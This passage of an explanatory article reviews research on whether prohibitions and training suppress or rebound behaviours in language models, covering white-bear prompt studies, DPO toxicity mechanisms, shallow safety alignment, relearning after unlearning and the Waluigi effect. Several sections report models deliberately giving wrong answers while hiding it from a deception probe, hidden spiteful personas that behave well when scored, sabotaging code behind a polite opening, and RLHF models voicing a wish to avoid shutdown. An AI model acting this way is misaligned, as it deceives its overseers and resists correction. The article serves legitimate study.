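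Imitation could also make a model rebound dramatically, in a way that people rarely do, because models learn from how people write about suppression, and fiction has many characters who suppress their anger until they lash out. The weak evidence psychologists have found for rebound in people would therefore be little reassurance. Researchers could test this by pretraining two otherwise identical models, one of them without such stories, and then penalizing spite equally in both.

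## Does telling a language model to avoid a concept make the concept more active?

Telling a model to avoid something, for example by adding "never be vindictive" to its instructions, changes the prompt but not the weights, so deleting the line undoes its effect. A prohibition therefore can't cause a rebound in later conversations. It could still cause immediate enhancement, in which the forbidden thing appears more often while the prohibition is in the prompt.

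Whether it does depends on the comparison, as it did with white bears. Suppose several prompts ask a model to write about farm animals, and a researcher reads off the probability that the next word is "sheep". These figures are invented:

| Prompt | Probability of "sheep" |
|---|---|
| Does not mention sheep | 0.001 |
| "Do not mention sheep", then 1,000 words of other text | 0.002 |
| "Do not mention sheep", with nothing after it | 0.008 |
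| "Include sheep" | 0.032 |

The prohibition makes "sheep" eight times as likely as if the prompt hadn't mentioned sheep, but only a quarter as likely as if the prompt had asked for them. The word is also four times as likely right after the prohibition as it is 1,000 words later. A researcher could use these numbers to argue either that prohibitions backfire or that they work.

Comparing the prohibition with a prompt that never mentions sheep also mixes two changes, because the prohibition both contains the word and forbids it. Language models often repeat words from their prompt, just as ordinary text often repeats words, so mentioning a word can make it more likely even when nobody forbids it. This effect is called priming by mention. To show that the prohibition itself backfires, an experiment needs another prompt that mentions sheep without requesting or forbidding them, and "sheep"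 must be more likely after the prohibition than after this neutral prompt.

### A rebound measured in bits

*Don't Think of the White Bear*, by Mann and colleagues, makes the most direct claim that prohibitions backfire in language models. Each of its 5,000 prompts names a topic, forbids one word, and then adds up to 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words) of distracting text, which the researchers treat as cognitive load. In one prompt, the topic is farm animals, the forbidden word is "sheep", and the added text is about cows and pigs. In others, the added text is bland filler or repeats earlier parts of the prompt. The researchers tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small (2019) to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B (2025).

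They measured how the forbidden word's probability changed with the amount of distracting text:

Δ = log₂ *p*(word | load) − average of log₂ *p*(word) at the highest loads

Δ is measured in bits, and each bit is a doubling, so the fall from 0.008 to 0.002 in the invented example gives a Δ of 2 bits. The researchers call a positive Δ "ironic rebound", though in psychologists' terms it would be closer to immediate enhancement, because the prohibition is still in the prompt. Eight of the nine models clearly showed a positive Δ. The researchers report that, on average, related text produced the strongest effect and repetition the weakest, but related text produced the largest total effect in only five of the nine models.

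The baseline is a problem because it is the model's own probability for the word after the longest distracting text, so every prompt in the comparison contains the prohibition. Δ therefore measures how much more likely the word is soon after the prohibition than long after it. Ordinary priming would produce the same pattern, since a model is more likely to repeat a word it has just read than one it read a thousand tokens earlier. The researchers also defined a score that compares each prompt with one of the same length that omits the prohibition, but they report no results for it. Those results would have shown whether the word became more likely than usual, though not whether merely mentioning it was responsible.

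The results don't fit Wegner's theory well either. He predicted that suppression would backfire when people are under load, but here the effect is strongest with little distracting text and shrinks as more is added. In the eight models that clearly showed the effect, it had halved within the first quarter of the load range, whatever the type of text. The paper's summary describes rebound as intensifying with longer distractors. That is hard to reconcile with these figures, or with a measure that by definition averages zero at the highest loads.

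Five of the nine models (GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Bloom-560M, OPT-2.7B and GPT-NeoX-20B) are base models, which were not trained to follow instructions. A base model treats "do not mention sheep" as text to continue, and sheep may well come up again in text that has just mentioned them. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, with almost no rebound, and none with repeated text. Mann and colleagues suggest that its training on synthetic data might explain this. Better instruction-following could also be part of the explanation, but not all of it, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B can also follow instructions and still showed the effect.

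Mann and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network responsible. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words to the current one, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct has about a thousand of them. The researchers disabled them one at a time and found that 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the effect. Heads in the earliest layers mostly made the forbidden word less likely, while the strongest amplifying heads were in layers 12 to 17. But the researchers did not test prompts that mention the word without forbidding it, so the amplifying heads may simply copy recent words.

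They also measured the probability of the next word, not whether the model wrote it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) looks at cases in which a model broke a prohibition. In just over a quarter of them, naming the word had raised its probability. In about 40%, the prohibition had lowered the probability, but not by enough to outweigh the pull towards the word from the network's late layers. Priming therefore causes some failures. It was the typical cause when the context pulled only weakly towards the forbidden word, but failures in those contexts were rare.

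### Reading the forbidden concept inside the model

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati examined activations as well as words. They chose 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, and wrote several versions of each prompt. For white bears, one version asks only for a description of an arctic environment. Others add an instruction to include a white bear, not to mention one, or not to mention flowers. Another forbids "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" without naming the bear. The researchers trained probes to recognise each concept and tested them on new examples. Each probe gives a score from 0 to 1.

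| Model | Concept absent | Forbidden by description | Model told to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

In all three models, a forbidden concept is much easier to detect than one the prompt doesn't mention, but harder to detect than one the model is told to include. Ramnauth and Scassellati say this is not the strong white bear effect, in which the forbidden concept would be easier to detect than the included one.

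A few of the researchers' measurements do show higher scores for forbidden concepts than for included ones. At layer 3 of Llama, a probe that read only the last token scored 0.67 for forbidden concepts and 0.37 for included ones. Word order may explain this, because "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, while "Include white bear in the description" ends with "description". When the probes read the concept's own words, the two scores were almost the same in the early layers (0.88 and 0.87 at layer 4), and the included concept scored higher in every later layer the researchers list. Even the high score for forbidden concepts at these words is not very informative, since a probe that reads the activations at the words "white bear" should detect that concept.

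Describing the forbidden concept instead of naming it avoids that problem, but a description specific enough to rule out polar bears can also activate the concept. The experiment has no prompt that refers to the concept without asking the model to include or avoid it, so it can't separate the effect of the prohibition from the effect of the reference.

Ramnauth and Scassellati then tested whether forbidden concepts influence what the model writes by measuring how close each text was in meaning to the concept. Texts written under a prohibition were slightly closer (by 0.012) than texts from prompts that didn't raise the concept, which they describe as leakage. For comparison, an instruction to include the concept added 0.12. But an unrelated prohibition, such as "do not mention flowers", moved the text about twice as far towards the concept (0.024) as forbidding the concept itself. Any prohibition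 seems to shift the text somewhat, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.012 comes from the forbidden concept in particular.

They removed outputs that named the forbidden concept before analysing the prohibition prompts, so their report that the model never named one doesn't show how often it obeyed. Their results for direct prohibitions cover 375 of 408 outputs. If all 33 missing outputs named the concept, the model broke the prohibition about 8% of the time, compared with naming the concept 10% of the time when the prompt didn't raise it. In that case, the prohibition neither backfired nor helped much.

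Finally, they measured attention to the words for the concept. On average, attention was slightly lower when the model was told to avoid the concept than when it was told to include it, but it was reliably higher in some heads, the strongest of them in layers 12 and 14. These are close to the layers where Mann and colleagues found the strongest amplifying heads in a closely related Llama model, but nobody has checked whether the heads are the same.

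### Telling a model not to think about aquariums

These experiments concern what a model may mention, whereas Wegner's instruction was about thinking. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to his instruction. Lindsey asked Anthropic's Claude models to copy out an ordinary sentence and, while doing so, either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The model writes the same sentence in both cases, so any difference in the activations comes from the instruction. Lindsey measured how closely the activations pointed in the direction that represents aquariums, and compared this with the directions for other, unrelated words.

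Every Claude model represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them than when told not to. Even when told not to, most models represented aquariums somewhat more strongly than the unrelated words. Lindsey also tried pairs of statements without an instruction, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". In Claude Opus 4.1, the gap between the positive and negative statements was much smaller than between the two instructions, or absent, so the model was responding to the instruction and not only to the word "not". In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the representation of a word they were told to think about faded by the last layer, where it could no longer affect the next word, while in older models it persisted to the end.

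Lindsey's experiment had no prompt that left out aquariums. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* repeated it on one of Google's open models and added such a prompt. Its most sensitive measure used a tool to turn activations into a written description, and another model scored from 0 to 100 how clearly the description referred to the concept. The average score was 54.4 when Gemma was told to think about the concept, 1.2 when told not to, and 0.04 when the prompt never mentioned it. Telling Gemma not to think about the concept therefore produced a score about 30 times higher than not mentioning it, but about 45 times lower than telling Gemma to think about it. This measure covered only eight concepts, but two other measures put the three prompts in the same order.

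Telling Gemma not to think about a concept also rarely led it to write about that concept. When told to think about a concept while copying a sentence, it changed the sentence in 712 of 2,500 attempts, usually by adding the concept. When told not to, it changed only four, each time removing a forbidden word that was already in the sentence. For example, when told not to think about bread while copying a sentence about bread baking in an oven, it wrote "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment."

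*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* extended the test to 14 open models with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. When the models were told not to think about a concept, it was close to as active as unrelated words, and often slightly more active. The gap between the "think" and "don't think" instructions did not clearly depend on model size, which the researchers take as a sign of a simple explanation. An instruction to think about something may mark the text that follows as worth attending to, and an instruction not to may mark it less strongly. The researchers have not traced the attention heads that would do this.

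The effect also appears when a model is given an image. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B wrote a fixed sentence about an image while instructed either to imagine another object or not to think about that object. In the later layers, the instruction to imagine the object produced the stronger representation for 95 to 99% of 150 objects. None of these experiments found that telling a model not to think about a concept makes the concept more active than telling the model to think about it.

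### Newer Claude models and the effect of the bare mention

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes tests on newer Claude models with a different measure. For each word, the method finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say that word later. While the model copies a sentence, the method produces a ranked list of words the model is in a position to say. A concept the model had been told to ignore appeared on these lists less often than one it had been told to concentrate on, but far more often than one that hadn't been mentioned. Words such as "damn" and "failure" often appeared alongside the ignored concept. Anthropic suggests that Claude is noticing that it failed to ignore the concept. Another explanation is that the model has learned to expect such words because human writing about failing to avoid a thought tends to contain them.

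The same team included a comparison that the other studies lack: a prompt that names the concept but gives no instruction about it. When the concept was an item such as a fruit, or the answer to a sum, merely naming it put it at the top of the list in most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on the concept raised the rate only a little, and telling it not to think about the concept left the rate about the same. This is strong evidence that mentioning a concept primes it. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task brought the rate well below that of the bare mention in every model tested.

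Claude appears much worse than Gemma at not thinking about something, but some of the difference may come from the scoring. The Claude test counted a trial as positive if the concept ranked first at any token in any layer, so one brief appearance was enough. Gemma also had brief appearances. Its average score under "don't think" was 1.2, but the highest-scoring token in each sentence averaged 10.3. Averaging over a sentence almost hides these spikes. The models may also actually differ. The study of 14 open models found that the "irrelevant to this task" wording gave no more control than "don't think" did, although that study also averaged over tokens.

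### Does the model need the concept in order to avoid it?

Probes can't show whether a model has to detect a concept to avoid it, because a representation can be present without affecting the model's output.

Anthropic's researchers tested this by removing the representation of the concept to be avoided. They gave Claude sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up an iron tower. They then asked it to name either the country or a country the sentence was not describing. Claude normally did both well on the 63 items. The researchers then removed the pattern for the implied answer (here, "France") from a band of layers somewhat before the middle of the network. Claude could still name the country, but when asked to avoid it, Claude gave that answer about five times as often as before. Removing the pattern for another item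 of the same kind had a much smaller effect.

This is the best evidence that a language model uses a representation of a forbidden thing to avoid it. It matches Wegner's idea that avoiding something requires detecting it, but not his further claim that detecting it makes it harder to avoid. In this experiment the representation helped, since removing it caused the failures. Removing the same pattern from later layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction, which suggests that the later layers represent the intention to say a word and the earlier ones represent what the sentence is about.

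A model has less control over a representation that its task depends on than over an unrelated one, such as the concept of aquariums when it writes a sentence about a sunset. In one test from the study of 14 open models, researchers instructed two Qwen models to answer questions about dangerous topics wrongly and to hide that they were doing so, while a probe for deception read their activations. The researchers then told the models that someone was using such a probe and that they should suppress the features it detects. The models kept giving wrong answers, and the probe's scores did not fall.

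Language models therefore reproduce only a modest part of the human finding. A forbidden concept is more active than an unmentioned one, and the main cause seems to be that the prompt mentions it. This supports Anderson and Huddleston's suggestion, at least in models, that naming the forbidden thought causes the trouble. Models also seem to need some representation of the concept to avoid it. The experiments have not shown that a prohibition makes a concept more active than a neutral mention would, or that a second task makes the prohibition backfire. None has tested for a true rebound within a conversation, which would require lifting the prohibition partway through and comparing the model with one that had read the same words without being forbidden anything.

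### What this means for an instruction not to be spiteful

The obvious advice for developers is to avoid naming what they don't want. *Semantic Gravity Wells* suggests several ways to do this, though it did not test them: forbidding a whole category ("do not mention any cities" instead of "do not say Paris"), asking for general terms, and describing the word indirectly. Indirect description looks least promising, since Ramnauth and Scassellati found that a concept forbidden by description was still easy to detect. Telling the model what to do instead avoids the problem more completely. Without mentioning spite, the developer of the spiteful assistant could ask it to stay courteous and to check every user's work with the same care.

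For the spiteful assistant, though, the benefit may be small, because an insulting message already introduces hostility and the word "vindictive" in the instructions may add little to it. The word would matter more in an ordinary conversation, where nothing else suggests hostility. The developer could test this by sending the same insults and friendly messages to four versions of the assistant (with no instruction, a neutral mention of vindictiveness, a prohibition, and a request for courtesy) and counting the spiteful replies from each.

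These studies tracked words and concepts, such as sheep, bears and aquariums, and none measured anything like spite. A model can represent vindictiveness strongly while writing a civil reply. The experiment in which people under time pressure made more sexist remarks after being told not to did concern a way of behaving, but it has no equivalent yet among these language model studies. Training against spite also avoids the main cause found in these experiments, which was mentioning the concept in the prompt.

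## When training removes a behaviour, does its source remain, and can the behaviour return stronger?

Researchers have mostly studied whether training removes the source of a behaviour in toxic language and refusals of harmful requests, because both are easy to count. The best-known early study concerns insults and swearing in GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019.

### What preference training did to toxicity in GPT-2

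Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, began by looking for the source of the toxicity. A neuron in a language model has two sets of weights. Its key, *k*, determines which activations set the neuron off, and its value, *v*, is the vector that the neuron then adds to the activations. A layer of neurons adds up all these contributions:

layer output = Σ *m*<sub>*i*</sub>*v*<sub>*i*</sub>,  *m*<sub>*i*</sub> = *φ*(*k*<sub>*i*</sub> · *h*)

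Here *φ* is a fixed function that stays close to zero when the activations *h* match the key poorly. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that recognised toxic online comments with 94% accuracy, then picked out the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest in direction to the probe. They gave GPT-2 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and scored its replies from 0 to 1 with an automated detector. The average score was 0.453. Subtracting just one of these value vectors from the activations lowered it to 0.305, so the vectors contribute to toxic replies.

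Next they trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and its toxicity score fell to 0.208. The toxic vectors and all the other weights hardly changed, but many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to a shift in the activations that reached the toxic neurons. These activations matched the neurons' keys less well, so the neurons fired less. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by making seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate, which raised the score back to 0.458.

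The source of the toxicity had therefore survived training. But the toxicity returned to almost exactly the level of the untreated model (0.458 against 0.453), so this was not a rebound effect.

The model is also a poor match for a person keeping a straight face, because its toxic neurons became less active. It resembles the earlier worked example in which training changed what activated the feature and left the output weight almost unchanged. The model kept its capacity for toxic text, but the prompts that used to trigger it did so less.

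Later work also found that DPO barely changes the weights, but its findings differ on which neurons matter. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models before DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to the activity levels those neurons have after DPO. If DPO works mainly by quieting these neurons, this should reproduce most of its effect. It reproduced 24% of the effect in GPT-2 Medium and less in the three larger models: 17% in Mistral-7B and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

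The rest came from small shifts in activity across all the neurons. Slightly more than half moved away from the toxic direction and the others moved towards it, leaving a modest net reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied the shifts of every neuron that had moved away, toxicity fell more than it had under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma.

So a behaviour may have no single source. A developer who found a "spite neuron" in the assistant, and saw that it no longer activated after training, would still know little about whether the spite was gone. Both studies also used base models and one training method. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were small because this kind of training penalises a model for straying far from its original predictions. Training without that penalty might alter the source more.

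### Safety training and the first words of a reply

A different sign of persistence is how much of a reply the training has affected. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two chat models, which developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, with the base models they came from. At each position in a harmful answer, they measured how differently the two models predicted the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

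*D* = Σ *p*(*w*) log [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]

The sum runs over every possible next token *w*, where *p* is the chat model's probability for that token and *q* is the base model's. The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. The measured divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so safety training had mainly changed how replies begin. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

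Changing how a model's replies begin can be enough for it to pass a safety test. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same change reduced Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned from ordinary writing that a refusal usually follows such an apology, so to produce refusals, training only has to make the apology more likely. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

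Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. People who write example replies almost never write one that starts to help with something harmful and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal gives the reward model few bad openings to penalise. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, add that the training signal weakens later in a reply, because later tokens influence less of the reply.

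In their measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 later on. The tokens that the base model still favoured over the chat model were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were explicitly harmful. Some of the late similarity may therefore reflect only shared habits of punctuation and wording, so a low divergence is not enough to show that a harmful disposition has survived. Better evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who found that when a chat model's reply has gone wrong at the start, the model tends to continue much as the base model would.

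How shallow safety training is depends on the method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens, averaged over three models. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but it trains the model to assess a conversation before committing to a decision, and the effect of training spreads across the whole assessment.

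A model's activations may also contain information that its words don't show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reads the activations partway through a reply, at an inserted copy of the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The longer a harmful reply runs, the more clearly these activations distinguish it from a harmless one, even as the model continues to write it. This complicates the picture of a thin civil surface over an untouched base model, because the model already had information that could have stopped the reply, but training had not connected it to the output.

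Training can take a shortcut unusually easily with refusals, because they start with stock phrases. But a spiteful reply can start politely, as when an assistant writes "Happy to help" and then supplies deliberately worse code. If the developer's training pairs mostly contrast open insults with polite replies, the easiest change is a more courteous opening. The developer could check for this by comparing the original and trained models on replies that begin civilly and turn spiteful halfway through.

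### Do models spring back?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why behaviour that developers have trained away would return. The paper's term for this tendency is elasticity, which has two parts. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution of outputs. Rebound means that the more deeply developers align a model, the faster it returns to that distribution when trained in the opposite direction. Later papers keep this usage, including *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which summarises the finding as more deeply aligned models reverting faster. Rebound in this sense differs from the psychologists' rebound, because a model could revert very fast without ever becoming worse than it was originally.

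The theory treats a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in few bits. A model of limited size that has to compress several datasets does best by favouring the largest, and pretraining data vastly outweighs the data developers use for alignment. Let *k* be the ratio of the two sizes. Ji and colleagues prove that a small amount of new data changes the model's fit to the alignment data about *k* times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end and pulled by the same force *F*:

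*F* ∝ |*D*<sub>*i*</sub>| · Δ<sub>*i*</sub>

Here |*D*<sub>*i*</sub>| is the size of dataset *i*, which corresponds to the spring's stiffness, and Δ<sub>*i*</sub> is how far the model's predictions move from that dataset. If there is a million times as much pretraining text as alignment text, the predictions move about a million times as far from the alignment text as from the pretraining text.

The proof assumes that the model learns all the data together, whereas developers train on one dataset after another. It also assumes a particular statistical shape for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem predicts only that a model will move back towards what pretraining taught it, not past that point. The springs in the analogy would not overshoot either, because they have no mass.

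To test resistance, Ji and colleagues trained three base models on each of three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the training. Each copy then answered new prompts. They trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward alignment) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (inverse alignment). Inverse alignment had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes large (0.227 against 0.323 for Llama3-8B on one pair of copies) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). On the safety dataset, the forward loss for the two Llama 2 models was only 0.3% to 6% higher.

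The result was consistent, at 27 out of 27, but loss depends on how predictable a text is as well as on how far the model has to change to produce it. If the earlier copies wrote plainer answers, training on those answers would give a lower loss even if neither direction were easier.

The rebound experiment bears more directly on the spiteful assistant. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either writing positive film reviews or giving safe answers. They then trained the same models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. Models with more of the desired training started out better, but declined faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first, then levelled off. In further experiments, the drop was steeper in larger models and models with more pretraining.

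The same pattern appeared when the models were trained for the undesired behaviour first and the desired one second. Elasticity is therefore not specific to bad behaviour. If a mostly civil model were trained to be spiteful, a little civil training should quickly undo that too.

The experiment can't show whether any of this is a rebound in the psychologists' sense, because every model received at least 1,000 examples of the desired behaviour before the opposite examples. Testing for a rebound would require a model that received only the opposite examples. Still, heavily trained models ended up worse than lightly trained ones after the same opposite examples, which is the strongest hint of a true rebound in this literature. A model with no desired training might have ended up better than either.

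Alternatively, a model that has trained longer on one narrow dataset may change faster in response to any new data. Training the comparison models for equally long on neutral text would show whether this is the cause. The second stage of the experiment also taught the unwanted behaviour directly, which encourages it much more strongly than an assistant's later training on, for example, legal documents would.

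### How far does unlearned behaviour come back?

Researchers use "unlearning" for training that aims to remove a capability or knowledge from a model, and not only the outputs that reveal it. They often test whether it worked by training the model a little more and measuring how much of the capability or knowledge returns. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used similar reasoning in 1885. He reported that he could relearn lists of syllables faster than he had first learned them, even when he could no longer recall them, and inferred that something had stayed in memory.

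To show that something remains after training removes a behaviour, researchers need to find that the model relearns it faster than a model that never had it. To show a rebound, they need to find that the behaviour becomes stronger than in a model that skipped the removal training but had the same further training. Many experiments include neither comparison.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of reducing toxic language. It cites earlier studies that recovered supposedly unlearned capabilities with very little further training, sometimes on loosely related material. Two of the five methods, DPO and negative preference optimisation (NPO), act on the model's outputs, and NPO uses only the unwanted ones. The other three act on activations. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes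 the activations on toxic text in a random direction, circuit breakers disrupt the processing that leads to harmful text, and the paper's own method, REPO, makes the activations on toxic text resemble those on civil text. The table gives average toxicity on prompts that none of the methods had trained on, before and after brief further training on ten toxic examples.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium, after detoxifying | GPT-2 Medium, after ten toxic examples | Gemma-2B, after detoxifying | Gemma-2B, after ten toxic examples |
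|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.513 | not reported | 0.486 | not reported |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.412 | 0.402 |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |

Ten examples brought back 46% of the toxicity that DPO had removed from GPT-2, and 25% of what it had removed from Gemma. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that the source survives DPO. Both models still ended well below their original toxicity levels.

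Two results did end above the original levels. GPT-2 went from 0.513 to 0.678 after circuit breakers and the ten toxic examples, and Gemma went from 0.486 to 0.579 after RMU and the same examples. These may not be rebounds, because the original models never received the ten examples, which would presumably have made them more toxic too. Neither result held in the other model, as Gemma ended below its original level after circuit breakers and GPT-2 ended below its own after RMU. Both methods disturb activations without teaching the model a better reply, so they may leave a model less stable when training resumes. Testing this would require giving the ten examples to an untreated copy.

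Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also trained the models further on 1,000 non-toxic examples. This is closer to the developer's situation when the assistant later trains on legal documents. Toxicity rose only slightly in the DPO-trained GPT-2, from 0.224 to 0.237. In Gemma it rose to 0.304, the same level as after training on the ten toxic examples. Harmless training can therefore bring back some of a behaviour, but it did not bring back most of it in these experiments.

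### The Waluigi effect

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) argues that after developers train a model to have a desirable property, users can more easily get the exact opposite out of it. For example, training an assistant to be civil would also make it easier to elicit spite. The argument is well known on AI forums, and the effect is named after Luigi's rival in Nintendo's Mario games. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

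Nardo's argument starts from the idea that a language model predicts text by assigning probabilities to the characters who might be speaking, and updates those probabilities as the conversation goes on. This is close to the persona selection model described earlier, and many of Nardo's critics accept it but dispute what follows from it.

Nardo then argues that rules tend to appear where people break them. If an online forum has a rule against discussing pink elephants, some of its members have probably been discussing them, and a model trained on the internet will have picked up this pattern. This is a reason to worry about written instructions, but a weaker reason to worry about training on civil replies, which need not state any rule.

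The next premise is that most of the information needed to describe a character specifies which traits matter, such as politeness or honesty, and very little specifies whether the character has them. So once training has located a polite character, it takes only a small change to get a rude one. A reply called *thoughts on the waluigi effect* objects that this should not happen with simple properties when the training data already contain both the property and its opposite. Human writing contains plenty of civility and spite, so a base model can already produce both. The premise looks stronger for an odd trait such as hating croissants, which is Nardo's own example. Even where the premise holds, a character that is easy to describe is not necessarily a likely one.

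Nardo also points out that stories pair heroes with villains who are their opposites. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita are kind and love dogs, so the viewer can guess that someone like Cruella de Vil will appear. But Roger and Anita do not turn into Cruella, and the assistant's side of a conversation is supposed to be a single character throughout.

Nardo's most original premise is that the change from a civil character to a spiteful one goes only one way. A spiteful character can pretend to be civil, so no number of civil replies rules it out. One spiteful reply does rule out the civil character, because that character would never be spiteful. Nardo concluded that conversations should drift towards the spiteful character and stay there.

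Readers in the comments found a flaw in Nardo's claim that the change is inevitable. Suppose the civil character always answers "A", the spiteful one answers "A" or "B" with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely. Each "A" then doubles the odds in favour of the civil character, and the chance of ever seeing a "B" never exceeds 50%, however long the conversation lasts. Another reader replied that models have limited memory. If a model can take only the last ten answers into account, the probability of the spiteful character never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a "B" will turn up eventually. Nardo accepted part of this and withdrew the claim.

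When a model can see 100 answers, that floor drops to about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, so the limited-memory argument has weakened as models handle longer conversations. The ratchet works better when lapses are rare, because if the spiteful character lapses in only one reply in 100, 100 civil replies lower its probability only from 50% to 27%. Another reader questioned the ratchet itself, because fiction contains gruff characters with kind hearts, so a rude line need not rule out a good character.

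The last premise is that RLHF cannot remove a spiteful character that behaves well while people are scoring it. In an invented example, a model starts with 60% of its weight on civil characters, 35% on openly spiteful ones and 5% on spiteful ones that hide it. If training eliminates the openly spiteful ones, the hidden ones rise to about 8%, but spiteful characters in total fall from 40% to 8%. One critic pointed out in the comments that a hidden spiteful character that writes the same replies as a civil one earns the same reward, so training has no way to favour it over the civil one. If the premise is true, it supports persistence but gives no reason to expect more spite than before.

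Nardo's evidence was thin. It included the chatbot that Microsoft launched in early 2023, which sometimes became hostile to users and, Nardo wrote, never became friendly again. One commenter thought that bad training explained this at least as well. Nardo also cited experiments in which models that had received more RLHF more often expressed a wish to avoid being shut down. That is an unwelcome side effect, but it is not the opposite of being helpful. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) describes the same type of side effect, in which training a model to be warmer makes it easier to misuse. A true Waluigi effect would have made the warmer model easier to turn cold or cruel.

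OpenAI has better evidence that models contain whole characters that training can bring forward. Its researchers trained models on incorrect information in particular subject areas, and the models then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions. Activation patterns that the researchers call "misaligned persona" features distinguished these models from aligned ones. But this training pushed the models towards bad behaviour, while the Waluigi effect concerns training towards good behaviour. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives the effect mathematically by treating a model as a combination of personas and working out how they change when training constrains the whole, but it does not test whether the effect occurs.

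The toxicity experiments come closer to a test. Researchers used DPO to train GPT-2 and Gemma to prefer civil text, and after ten toxic examples both models were still less toxic than before that training. A strong Waluigi effect should have left them more toxic. Ji and colleagues found that heavily trained models ended up worse than lightly trained ones, which points the other way, but they had no untreated model for comparison, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this result.

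### Removing the source, or never forming it

Most of the evidence that training always leaves a behaviour's source in place comes from training methods that score outputs. REPO, designed by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, also acts on the model's internal activations. A small second network is trained to distinguish the model's activations on toxic text from those on civil text, while the model is trained to make them indistinguishable and keep its predictions on civil text the same. REPO changed the neurons most aligned with toxicity much more than DPO or NPO did. In the relearning test, the ten toxic examples restored 29% of the lost toxicity in GPT-2 and 16% in Gemma, and the 1,000 non-toxic examples restored almost none in either.

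Some of the source may still have survived, but the small rise does not prove it, because even a model that had never produced toxic text would learn something from ten toxic examples.

A more thorough approach is to keep the material out of pretraining, so that the source never forms. Ji and colleagues recommend cleaning the pretraining data, arguing that this makes the model's final behaviour easier to shape, though they consider it expensive. In their spring analogy, filtering changes what the stiff spring pulls towards, so a model that slid back to its pretraining would return to something harmless.

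*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, discussed earlier, found that reducing the amount of toxic text in pretraining made output less toxic at first but could make later detoxification less effective. Developers who plan to train against a behaviour may therefore get worse results if they first filter examples of it out of the pretraining data.

Spite would also be harder to filter than swearing. Revenge appears throughout novels, history books, court records and news reports, usually without words a filter could catch, and a model that had read none of it would understand people badly. Filtering would not prevent spite that agents learn from competitive training, the other route that Macé and colleagues described.

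## Does penalising displays of anger teach a model to hide it?

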